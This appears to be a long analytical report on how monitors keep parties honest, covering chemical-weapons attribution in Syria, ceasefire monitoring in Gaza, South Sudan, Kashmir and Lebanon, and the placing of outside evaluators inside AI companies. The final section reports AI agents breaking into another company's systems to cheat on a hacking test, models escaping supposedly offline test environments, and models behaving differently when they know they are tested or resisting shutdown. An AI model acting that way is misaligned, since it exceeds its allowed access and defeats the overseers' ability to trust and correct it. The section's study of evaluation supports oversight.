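The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also prefers consensus, but its members can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. In 2018 they used this rule to give its inspectors the power to say who committed violations, a power the Ukraine mission lacked.

From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. It could say whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate, joint UN-OPCW body to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, vetoed the body's renewal in late 2017.

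Britain then proposed that the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Its members approved the proposal on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the treaty didn't give the OPCW this power. Its argument had some force, since the treaty doesn't explicitly provide for a standing team to attribute attacks. But if Russia was right, it could have used its Security Council veto to stop any international body from naming a culprit it wanted to protect.

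The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team separate from the fact-finding mission. In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. The team later blamed the air force for other attacks, and in 2024 it blamed the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015. The 2024 finding is some evidence that the team applied the same rules to the government's enemies.

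Syria refused to let the new team into the country, so investigators had to rely on satellite images, videos, samples others had collected, outside experts and interviews with witnesses abroad. Russia and Syria criticised the findings for relying on remote evidence. Syria still admitted other OPCW teams from time to time, which suggests that separating attribution from other inspections can protect some access.

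The findings led to a modest penalty in April 2021, when the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

### The dispute over Douma

The most damaging challenge to the OPCW came from some of its own inspectors. On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the deaths on a government chemical attack and bombed Syrian targets a week later, before inspectors had reached the site. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas. It had examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof and the other on a bed below a hole in the ceiling.

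In May 2019 someone leaked an internal engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who thought the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Only the government and its allies had aircraft there, so the fact-finding mission's account of the cylinders suggested who was responsible, even though the mission had no power to assign blame. Later that year WikiLeaks published an email in which another inspector complained that managers' edits to a draft report misrepresented the evidence.

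An inquiry commissioned by the OPCW into the leaks reported in February 2020 that both inspectors had broken the organisation's confidentiality rules. It found that Henderson had only assisted the fact-finding mission and was not a member of it, which Henderson disputed. The other inspector had been a member but had left before most of the analysis was done, the inquiry found. Fernando Arias, the director general, said that the two men couldn't accept that the evidence didn't support their views.

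The inquiry could have answered the charge more fully, because it investigated how the documents had leaked but not whether Henderson's engineering was right. The inspectors' seniority and conduct are relevant to how much they knew, but even a junior inspector could have analysed a cylinder correctly.

A better reply came in January 2023, when the Investigation and Identification Team published its own report on Douma. The team considered the theory that someone had staged the attack, and asked independent specialists to analyse the damage and model how the gas spread. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could identify. The report is much stronger evidence than the leaked assessment, but it came nearly four years after the leak. By then Russia had used the inspectors' complaints to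 attack the OPCW's other findings.

The OPCW could have reduced the damage by publishing the disagreement in the original report, along with its reasons for rejecting Henderson's view. Readers would then have learned about the dissent from the OPCW and could have compared the two arguments. Publishing dissents does give a hostile government something to quote, and a government that seconds an inspector could press for a dissent. But a monitor should expect any serious disagreement it leaves out to become public anyway.

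### The Board of Peace's reports on Gaza

The Board of Peace shows how a monitor can look partial when it says who committed some violations but not others. US President Donald Trump created and chairs the Board, which oversees his plan for ending the war between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza. A ceasefire began in October 2025, and the next month the UN Security Council endorsed the plan and asked the Board for a written report every six months.

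Besides monitoring, the Board negotiates with the parties, raises money for reconstruction and supervises the Palestinian committee that is supposed to govern Gaza, so when it reports on the plan's progress it is also judging its own work. Israel is a member, but Hamas is not. In March, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) predicted that a board made up of states seeking American favour would probably divert attention from Israel's actions.

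The Board of Peace's first report, *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026), seemed to bear this out. Dated 15 May, it identifies Hamas's refusal to disarm and give up control as the "principal obstacle" to the plan. It describes ceasefire violations on a "near daily basis", some of them serious, with civilians among the dead, but does not name who committed them. *Hamas refusal to disarm is still main obstacle* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the Board asked the Security Council to use all means at its disposal to press Hamas and other Palestinian factions to accept the Board's proposals.

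Critics called this one-sided and warned it could lead back to war (Borger, 2026, *Board of Peace focus on Hamas risks return to war in Gaza*). Israel was still carrying out air strikes, and its troops held at least 60% of Gaza instead of the agreed 53%, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Gershon Baskin, an Israeli analyst who took part in unofficial talks with Palestinian groups, supported the Board's plan but rejected its account of the deadlock. He said Hamas was willing to start disarming if Israel carried out its commitments at the same time (Britské listy, 2026, *Kritici varují, že zaměření Trumpovy takzvané "Rady míru" na Hamás hrozí návratem*).

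The Board's written report applied different rules to the two sides. It named Hamas when discussing disarmament, where Hamas was at fault, but named nobody when discussing ceasefire violations, many of which were Israel's. The Board had reason to single out Hamas on disarmament, because Hamas had not accepted the Board's disarmament plan by May, and a monitor may reasonably say which unkept promise is holding up the rest. Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's representative for Gaza, also told the Security Council that Israel had to meet its obligations, and mentioned the killing of Palestinians and the restrictions on aid, according to AP's *UN Security Council is Urged to Press Hamas to Disarm*.

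The facts had changed by the second report, in November. According to The Irish Times' *Trump's Board of Peace accuses Israel and Hamas* (2026), Hamas had agreed in July to a Board plan for giving up its weapons, but Israel had rejected it, saying it would not withdraw until Hamas was dismantled.

This time the Board named both parties. It criticised Israel for continuing its strikes, restricting supplies and failing to make the decisions needed for a new Palestinian police force. It criticised Hamas for continuing its military activity and taxing goods entering Gaza. It added that neither side could use the other's delays to excuse its own, according to AP's *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026). On the day news of the report spread, Israeli troops began the first ground offensive Israel had publicly announced since the ceasefire took effect, according to The National's *Israel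 and Hamas failing to meet Gaza ceasefire commitments* (2026).

The November report is some evidence against Carnegie's prediction. As with Kydd's friendly mediators, criticism of Israel carries more weight from a board that includes Israel and has an American president as chairman. But Basem Naim, a senior Hamas official, called the report "pure disinformation" and accused the Board of giving Israel cover.

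### Whether equal criticism is impartial

An impartial monitor will criticise one side more if that side breaks the rules more often. A monitor that has lost one side's trust may be tempted to criticise both sides equally instead, which looks fair but is not.

Suppose one party commits 90 violations and its rival commits 10. If the monitor criticises both equally and each loses 30 points of support as a result, the first party loses a third of a point per violation and the second loses three points, nine times as much. The first party could halve its violations without reducing the criticism it receives, so it has little reason to try.

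If one party commits nine times as many violations as the other, monitors who apply the same rules to both will blame it nine times as often, and its supporters will probably call that bias. The Nordic monitors in Sri Lanka took this risk when they published totals that attributed far more violations to the Tamil Tigers than to the government. Totals can also be lopsided because monitors have better access to one side, or because the other side seldom breaks the particular rules being monitored.

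The violence in Gaza appears to have been very unequal. According to The Irish Times, more than 1,600 Palestinians, including many civilians, and five Israeli soldiers died there between the start of the ceasefire and mid-November 2026. Deaths are an imperfect measure of violations. Israel has far more firepower, so one Israeli violation can kill more people, and some of the Palestinians may have died attacking Israeli troops. But a difference this large would be hard to explain if the two sides had used force equally.

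The parties' own counts don't settle who violated the Gaza ceasefire, because each side counted the other's violations by its own definition. Gaza's government media office counted at least 282 Israeli violations in the first month, according to Common Dreams' *One Month Into Ceasefire, Israel Continues 'Silent Genocide' in Gaza* (2025). The Israeli military counted 46 Palestinian violations in about the first seven weeks, according to the Long War Journal's *Terrorist uses aid route to fire at Israeli troops* (2025). Some of those 46 were cases in which Israeli forces had killed people for crossing the line around Israeli-held territory and approaching troops. A Palestinian official might count the same deaths as Israeli violations.

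Different kinds of broken promise are also hard to compare. Hamas had promised to give up its weapons, while Israel had promised to stop fighting, let in aid and withdraw in stages. No formula can determine how many blocked aid trucks are as bad as one hidden rocket. A monitor can avoid much of this difficulty by reporting on each promise separately instead of deciding which party is worse overall.

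The November report did some of this, and it made more specific criticisms of Israel than of Hamas. In a briefing to the Security Council on 30 November, Mladenov came closer than the report to setting rules that an observer could check. According to Arab News, he said that Israel should stop any strike that wasn't a response to an immediate threat, and that Hamas should stop carrying weapons, digging tunnels and blocking aid convoys. If the Board published a list of incidents with the date, place, evidence and party responsible for each, readers could check whether it was holding both sides to these rules.

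## Keeping a monitor at work when consent or money is withdrawn

A monitor can keep reporting honestly for years after its reports have stopped making any difference. Its host may close roads and airspace, its donors may stop paying, or governments may ignore its findings. Any of these weakens deterrence. A mission can also end because the governments that renew its mandate no longer agree, as happened to the OSCE mission in Ukraine.

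### South Sudan's monitors from 2014 to 2018

South Sudan's civil war began in December 2013, less than three years after independence, between forces loyal to President Salva Kiir and rebels led by his former deputy, Riek Machar. In January 2014 the two sides signed a truce. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), a bloc of East African states, set up a Monitoring and Verification Mechanism to check whether they kept it. *Ceasefire Monitoring in South Sudan 2014–2019* (Verjee, 2019) reconstructs the mechanism's first five years from more than 90 interviews and written responses.

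The UN already had nearly 7,000 military personnel in the country, but IGAD and its backers created a separate mission, partly because the government distrusted the UN and American officials thought it too slow. The neighbouring states also wanted information for themselves, and one of the first senior officers called the mission "an intelligence operation for everyone". The mission finished its first investigation in April, after some of the worst fighting of the war. It couldn't operate without the UN's bases and transport.

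The rebels never fully took part in the monitoring, because the headquarters were in Juba, the capital, which the government held. After government forces detained some of the rebels' delegates, the rebels withdrew them. In August 2014 fighters aligned with the rebels took six monitors and three helicopter crew hostage, and a government officer on the team died in captivity. IGAD protested but took no substantial action. In December 2018 government security officers detained, robbed and beat three monitors.

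IGAD was also leading the peace talks, and its mediators had little interest in the monitors' findings. A former mediation official told Verjee that they "never used the reports" and resisted publicising them. The first summaries came out in August 2014 and the first full reports in mid-2015. Publication stopped when the war resumed in 2016 and again during new talks.

Some of the suppression went further. One monitor recalled being instructed not to report a particular violation. A former observer estimated that a chairman of the mission had rejected 30% of the draft reports during the observer's time there, and that most of the rejected drafts blamed the government. Accurate reporting by patrols is not enough to make a mission honest if someone at headquarters decides which findings to release.

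A peace agreement in August 2015 replaced the mechanism with a new one, which at first kept the core of the old staff and procedures. It reported to a new oversight commission in Juba, but the two often quarrelled. Serious violence between the parties fell significantly for about a year. The parties had agreed to limit the troops each could keep in Juba. The government had more than the limit and far more than the rebels, but the monitors couldn't establish how many. In July 2016 fighting broke out in the city and the war spread. A senior observer said, "In 2017, we did nothing."

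By 2019 donors had spent more than $130 million on the monitoring, at least $93 million of it American support in kind. The monitors had documented more than 100 significant violations, and Verjee thinks several hundred more probably occurred. His interviewees disagreed about whether the monitoring had deterred violence. The parties angrily denied the worst findings, which suggests that blame mattered to them. They also paid attention to some specific recommendations to withdraw troops from places where they kept clashing. Verjee concludes that sending monitors was probably right, but that IGAD and its partners could have done almost everything better.

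### How the money ran out

A new peace agreement in September 2018 turned the mission into the Ceasefire and Transitional Security Arrangements Monitoring and Verification Mechanism (CTSAMVM). The agreement provided for national monitors, trained South Sudanese who would investigate alongside the international staff. By February 2019 none had deployed, and the mechanism said it had no income to pay for them. Eye Radio's *National ceasefire monitors accuse int'l community of 'sabotage'* (2019) reports that officers representing the parties blamed the donors, who one officer said had "so many different agendas".

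The officers had a fair complaint, because the agreement the parties signed had promised national monitors. National monitors would also have known the country, which many of the foreign officers did not. But donors had reason to hesitate before paying the parties' own appointees to investigate the parties. Funding was still a problem in 2022, when the head of the oversight commission asked the government to budget for "the nationals within the mechanism", according to The Radio Community's *RJMEC asks government to support its activities after U.S cuts funding*.

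In July 2022 the United States pulled out of both monitoring bodies because, the State Department said, South Sudan had failed to meet reform milestones (VOA, *US Withdraws From Peace Monitoring Groups in South Sudan*, 2022). The Wilson Center estimated that the United States provided up to 40% of the two bodies' budgets and warned that withdrawal could lead to more violence. The United States wanted to penalise the government, but much of the harm fell on the monitors. A government that breaks a ceasefire may even gain from losing its monitors, although South Sudan's government publicly asked the Americans to reconsider, according to Sudans Post (2022).

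The peace agreement was breaking down by 2025. In March, Kiir's government put Machar, who was vice president again, under house arrest, and it later charged him with treason. Later that year, the British ambassador, speaking also for Norway, said that the ceasefire was "no longer holding", according to Sudan War Monitor's *Diplomats report "consistent breaches" of South Sudan's fragile peace*. The oversight commission had not met for about seven months.

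In January 2026 CTSAMVM closed three of its six field teams. Its chairman announced the cut in February and reported 407 alleged violations between August 2025 and January 2026, according to Eye Radio's *CTSAMVM chief demands recommitment to ceasefire as peace monitoring downsizes* (2026). He also complained that the monitors had been denied air access.

The count averages about 68 allegations a month. In August 2026 the Juba team spent five days on a patrol to Yei, where the mission had closed its base, to investigate an abduction. As a rough estimate, if every allegation needed a patrol that long and the teams never rested, six teams could investigate about half of the allegations and three teams about a quarter.

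CTSAMVM recorded only 29 allegations in April 2026, according to Eye Radio's *CTSAMVM* (2026). The violence may have eased, but a mission with half as many teams would also hear of fewer incidents. The conflict database ACLED counted 1,071 incidents of political violence between January and late November, or about 100 a month, according to Enquête Plus' *Moins de moyens pour l'ONU à l'approche du scrutin*. The two counts use different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many incidents the monitors missed.

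The UN force that the monitors relied on for armed escorts was shrinking too. It went from 28 sites to 18 in February, and in April the Security Council lowered the force's maximum size from 17,000 troops to 12,000, according to AP's *UN Votes To Cut The Peacekeeping Force In South Sudan* (2026).

The remaining teams kept working. At the end of August, the chairman presented a report on killings and fighting in Nasir County on 5 May, according to Radio Tamazuj's *CTSAMVM warns of erratic security as funding shortages hamper monitoring* (2026). The report came nearly four months after the event, too late to prevent retaliation.

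Kiir dissolved the transitional government in September. *South Sudan's Elections Next Month Risk Unraveling a Fragile Peace, Envoys Warn* (Machol and Lederer, 2026) quotes an International Crisis Group official who feared that a rushed election would finish off the agreement. Xinhua's *South Sudan ceasefire monitors raise alarm over election security* (2026) reports that in October a government representative asked the monitors for more patrols and faster reports before the vote. The election commission then postponed the vote from 22 December to 11 February 2027. The monitors had no confirmed funding for the extra weeks and asked IGAD what to do, according to Radio Tamazuj's *Election delay puts South Sudan ceasefire monitors in limbo* (2026).

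On 3 December the chairman announced that all monitoring, verification and reporting would stop on 31 December, according to Xinhua's *South Sudan ceasefire monitors face operation shutdown over funding shortfall* (2026). South Sudan is due to hold its election six weeks later.

### The observers India stopped talking to

The UN has had military observers in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, since 1949. After their war in 1971, the two countries agreed on a new Line of Control and promised to settle their disputes between themselves. India has argued ever since that this agreement ended the observers' role. It has filed no complaints with them since January 1972 and restricts their movements on its side of the line, though it still gives them housing and transport. Pakistan disagrees and still files complaints.

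The observers may be honest, but they hear one army's accusations and see little of the other side. A count based on these complaints would make India look like the only violator. The observers also play little part in stopping the fighting. India and Pakistan used direct contact between their military commanders to renew their ceasefire in 2021 and to halt four days of fighting in May 2025, though the United States also claimed credit for the 2025 truce.

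The mission survives because ending it would require a Security Council decision. Its mandate has no expiry date, and its money comes from the UN's regular budget instead of voluntary contributions. It also has only a few dozen observers and costs little, so few governments have reason to start a quarrel over it. Pakistan values the mission as a sign that Kashmir is still an international dispute, and India objects to it for the same reason.

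### The end of the UN force in Lebanon

By contrast, the mandate of the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) lapsed unless the Security Council renewed it, so the United States could end the mission by vetoing a renewal. In August 2025 the Council unanimously approved a final extension to 31 December 2026. Ya Libnan's *Replace UNIFIL with a mission designed to deliver peace* (2026), an editorial that favours a new mission, attributes the decision to sustained American and Israeli opposition to another open-ended renewal.

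The UN created UNIFIL in 1978 to oversee an Israeli withdrawal from southern Lebanon. After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group, UNIFIL also had to help keep Hezbollah's weapons out of the south. Israel says the force failed, because Hezbollah built extensive military infrastructure near the border and used it to attack Israel from 8 October 2023, according to The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026). Lebanon wanted the force to stay and warned of a security vacuum.

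Israel is right about the result, but UNIFIL's task was to help the Lebanese army, which was too weak to disarm Hezbollah and lacked the political backing to try. More thorough inspections could have exposed more of the build-up without removing it. UNIFIL has also reported on Israel, which invaded again in March 2026 and holds a zone about 10 kilometres deep inside Lebanon. UNIFIL's departure will leave fewer outside witnesses to what either side does there.

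After 31 December, UNIFIL will have up to a year to withdraw. It may protect UN staff and convoys and watch the area around its own positions, but its general patrols and ceasefire monitoring will end, according to Libnanews' *UNIFIL*. The UN plans to send most of the troops home by 30 June 2027.

Several governments have proposed what should follow Unifil, but most of the proposals are not for a monitor. EU foreign ministers agreed in October on a three-year mission to advise and train the Lebanese army and police, according to Shorouk News. France and Italy plan to lead a coalition supporting Lebanon, and Germany has suggested an EU force. In July, *Security Council weighs post-Unifil plan for Lebanon as Israel talks continue* (Massoud and Rose, 2026) reported that any future UN mission depended on progress in the security talks between Israel and Lebanon. By November those talks had produced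 a plan for gradual Israeli withdrawal, but it had stalled.

The Security Council was still considering who would monitor the Blue Line, the UN-drawn line between Israel and Lebanon, when *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission* (Kossaify, 2026) reported on 20 November that there was no word of a replacement for UNIFIL. All 15 members had just reaffirmed their support for the force. When asked whether that support extended beyond 31 December, the Council's president replied, "I will not comment on that" (Naharnet, *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon*, 2026).

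The UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO), which has had unarmed observers in the Middle East since 1948, is one candidate to take over in Lebanon, where some of them already work alongside UNIFIL. Its head, Patrick Gauchat, said that governments were discussing a larger role for it there, according to El Balad. But he said that observers can't provide the security, medical care, evacuation and mine clearance that troops do. If UNTSO takes over, someone else will have to provide these, or the observers will be confined to the safer roads. The monitors in South Sudan had the same problem when UN escorts weren't available.

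Neither renewal rule is clearly better. An open-ended mandate protects a monitor from a hostile government but can keep it in place long after it has stopped being useful. An expiry date forces sponsors to review the mission, but any government with a veto can then threaten to end it. One compromise is to review the mission on a fixed date but let it continue unless the sponsors vote to end it.

### Early signs of decline

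Sponsors have more choices if they notice a mission's decline before it loses its staff or its mandate.

| Early sign | Case | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One party stops filing complaints | Kashmir, from 1972 | State in every report which side supplied information; help the parties set up a direct line |
| The host blocks flights or roads | South Sudan, 2026 | Publish each refusal with its date and place; have sponsors raise it within days |
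| Headquarters delays or withholds reports | South Sudan, 2014–2018 | Set publication deadlines that mediators can't change |
| Nobody answers for an attack on monitors | South Sudan, 2014 | Agree on penalties before deployment |
| One donor supplies a large share of the budget | South Sudan, before 2022 | Recruit other donors and build a reserve for several months' work |
| Field teams close but the area stays the same | South Sudan, 2026 | Cut the list of tasks and say which areas nobody is watching |
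| A party bars certain monitors | Sri Lanka, 2006; Iran, 2023 | Keep trained replacements from several blocs ready |
| A government with a veto opposes renewal | Lebanon, 2025 | Agree on a successor before approving the final mandate |

Most of these responses need help from governments that may be the ones withdrawing consent or money. Publishing the host's refusals is the cheapest response and usually needs nobody's permission, but it could provoke the host into refusing more.

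### Whether a weak monitor is worse than none

A weak monitor can do harm if people believe it detects more than it does. In the example from the first section, the chance of cheating after a clean report was about 5% when the monitor detected 80% of violations, but about 18% when it detected only 10%. An aid agency that didn't know cuts had reduced detection that far would still assume 5%, and might send staff down a road it would otherwise avoid.

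The closest case in South Sudan is Juba in 2016. Machar returned to the capital that April under an agreement that limited the government's troops there, and the monitors couldn't tell whether the government had complied. When fighting started in July, his forces were heavily outnumbered. But nobody has shown that he came back because he trusted the monitors. He was under strong foreign pressure to join the new government, and his commanders could see soldiers in the streets for themselves.

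A weak monitor gives false assurance only to readers who don't know how weak it is. Commanders usually know, because they are blocking the roads. Foreign governments, aid agencies and civilians are easier to mislead. A mission can remove much of this risk by printing on the first page of every report where its teams went, where they couldn't go and how many allegations they never investigated, though it may be reluctant to do so if it is worried about its next grant.

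A different kind of harm arises when governments pay for a monitor to avoid taking harder action. Better labelling won't prevent this, since those governments already know the mission is weak. Closing the mission would remove their excuse but wouldn't necessarily make them act.

The main argument for keeping a weak mission is that it still keeps a record and gives the parties someone to talk to. Gauchat said that when there were hundreds of violations a day in UNTSO's area, its presence showed the parties they were being watched and encouraged restraint. One South Sudanese interviewee told Verjee that seeing monitors helped people believe in the peace, and that some restraint was better than none. A small mission can also expand or move quickly if conditions improve. *United Nations Truce Supervision Organization* (Hilding Norberg, Mood and Bardalai, 2024) found that UNTSO observers had helped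 set up or reinforce at least 14 other missions.

Much of this testimony comes from people with ties to the missions, including Gauchat, who runs UNTSO, and Robert Mood, who used to run it. The record is also less valuable if nobody can use it. Several lawyers told Verjee that the South Sudan reports would be inadequate in court, and many monitors had no experience of interviewing witnesses. At one stage the mission had only five women, and some rape victims refused to speak to male observers. The channel of communication was also limited in South Sudan, where the mission had little contact with the rebels early on, and India doesn't use the one in Kashmir.

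The case for keeping a monitoring mission in place is strongest when the mission is cheap, the monitors say openly in their reports what they can't see, and both parties still talk to them. It is weak when the monitors are in serious danger and spend most of their time at headquarters.

### Repairing, replacing or closing a mission

Repairing a monitoring mission makes sense when the parties still cooperate and the problem is the mission itself or its budget. Many of South Sudan's early problems were of this kind. Sponsors could have trained the monitors, recruited more women and taken control of the reports away from the mediators. Emergency money could also have kept the 2026 teams working through the election. The money would not have opened closed airspace or made anyone act on the findings, so donors should have asked for access in return.

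Replacing a monitor is better when a party objects to that particular one but would accept another. The new mission must differ in whatever caused the objection. South Sudan's monitors changed their name twice, but they were still denied access and violators still went unpunished. The old and new missions should also overlap. In Sudan in 2005, the commission monitoring the Nuba Mountains ceasefire handed its work to a UN mission that was already arriving. Lebanon may have no such handover, since UNIFIL's monitoring ends on a fixed date and its successor depends on talks that could take much longer.

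Sponsors should consider closing a mission when no ceasefire is left to monitor, or when neither side will let it work. Verjee questions what monitors can do once "even the pretense of a ceasefire" has gone, and notes that the South Sudan mission had no defined exit strategy. Without one, it continued until the donors lost interest. Sponsors could instead decide at the start what would trigger a review, such as three months without access to the main front.

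War isn't always a reason to close a mission, because observers may be useful again when the fighting stops. UNTSO has outlasted several wars by changing where its observers work and which agreement they monitor. Sponsors can keep a small office with a few experienced staff during the fighting, provided they stop calling its work ceasefire monitoring.

A mission that does close still has duties to the people who helped it. Its files may name villagers who reported soldiers or rebels and who will still live there after the monitors leave. Before the last patrol, the mission should move the files somewhere secure, warn its sources, pass unfinished investigations to another body and tell aid agencies which roads nobody will be checking.

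## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions on its own, such as writing and running code. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been offline, and had then entered other organisations' systems.

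Outsiders had tested both companies' models before, but often for only a few days just before release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, five business days to test a model called Astra, but SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Tests at that stage can't show what a model did during training or when the company's own staff used it. Many researchers believe outsiders stationed permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Nobody can verify that, but such observers would have had a chance to see how OpenAI ran its tests.

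On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models, records or staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Later that month, six technology companies endorsed outside evaluation in a White House accord.

Embedding should raise *d*, the chance that an evaluator detects a problem. But a company that opens its records will probably want more control over what the evaluator publishes, which lowers *h*, the chance that the evaluator reports a problem it has detected. As an invented example, suppose the public thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem. An outside evaluator would detect such a problem 30% of the time and report 90% of what it detected. An embedded evaluator would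 detect it 70% of the time but, because of the company's restrictions, report only 40% of what it detected. After a clean report from either evaluator, the public's estimate would fall to about 15%. If the embedded evaluator could report 90% of what it detected, the estimate would fall to about 8%.

### Five agreements compared

In September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture bought in 2026, leads the work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of the Berkeley nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had moved into its offices with nearly the same access as its own staff, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

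OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes descriptions of each evaluator's work. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mainly to advise OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than monitoring.

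Transluce published its terms in detail. Many of the other terms come from press accounts, including Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. In the table, "not reported" means that these announcements and accounts don't mention a term, though the contract may cover it.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and METR |
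|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Employee-like access promised; details unsettled in October | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to agreed questions | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
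| Duration | Not reported | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Not reported |
| Who approves staff | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI | Not reported |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | Anthropic | Not reported | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and workspace | METR takes no payment |
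| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Promised; details unsettled | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Not reported | Not reported |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Not reported | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Not reported |
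| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls the text, but may publish nothing on internal-only models | Not reported |
| Appeal | None reported, but METR may dispute redactions publicly | Not reported | None reported, but Apollo may explain the effect of redactions | OpenAI executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Not reported |
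| Other ties | Free use of models; earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports | Joint business group since December 2025 | Earlier joint research | Fuller assessment planned for early 2027 | Free use of models; earlier assessments |

Anthropic gave METR more editorial freedom than it had reportedly offered evaluators shortly before. In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's reports.

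### How close the terms come to the evaluators' own conditions

In an open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, argues that companies should choose independent evaluators, embed several of them, let them publish, protect them from retaliation and give them the access of a highly privileged employee. The signatories include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, but also people who run or work for evaluators such as Transluce and METR. Those from evaluators would benefit from better access and more secure funding, so a company could reasonably treat the letter as one side's position in a negotiation.

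The letter cites a standard called AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. In its answers, SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra, and noted the standard's advice that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI include about 30 weekdays, some over Christmas and New Year. Apollo has four months, but it has to answer harder questions.

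METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the Forum's condition on access. The Forum would exclude only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, whereas Anthropic also excludes the architecture of its models. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it, but the company still decides whether to share them.

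None of the published terms gives OpenAI's evaluators the access that Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Apollo has asked for employee-level access but doesn't have it yet. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concludes that the company hasn't kept its chief executive's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as carrying out the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

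Narrower access matters most when the company sets the limits. Apollo is allowed to examine only agreed claims about particular models over set periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to hide evidence just because it looks bad. Apollo can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps that promise, because it can't read the withheld material. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that studies AI, gives an example of what evaluators could miss. A model might resist shutdown less often in a test because its developer trained it to pass that test, and only the training records would show this.

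Apollo and OpenAI have found in earlier research that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, a problem that no contract can solve. Access to ordinary internal use helps because a model that an OpenAI engineer is using for routine work has less reason to behave as if it were in a test. Apollo will therefore look at whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, as well as in tests designed to provoke this.

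Six people may be too few to use such broad access well. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's team would spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

As in a search for hidden weapons, random sampling works much better against common violations than rare ones. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 100, a random sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, the chance is about 3%. To find rare cases, evaluators need either software that can search far more records or the company's own list of suspicious ones. METR will have OpenAI's monitoring records for one training run, which may help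 it more than several extra readers would. It will also need to search outside those records, because OpenAI's monitors may have missed some misbehaviour.

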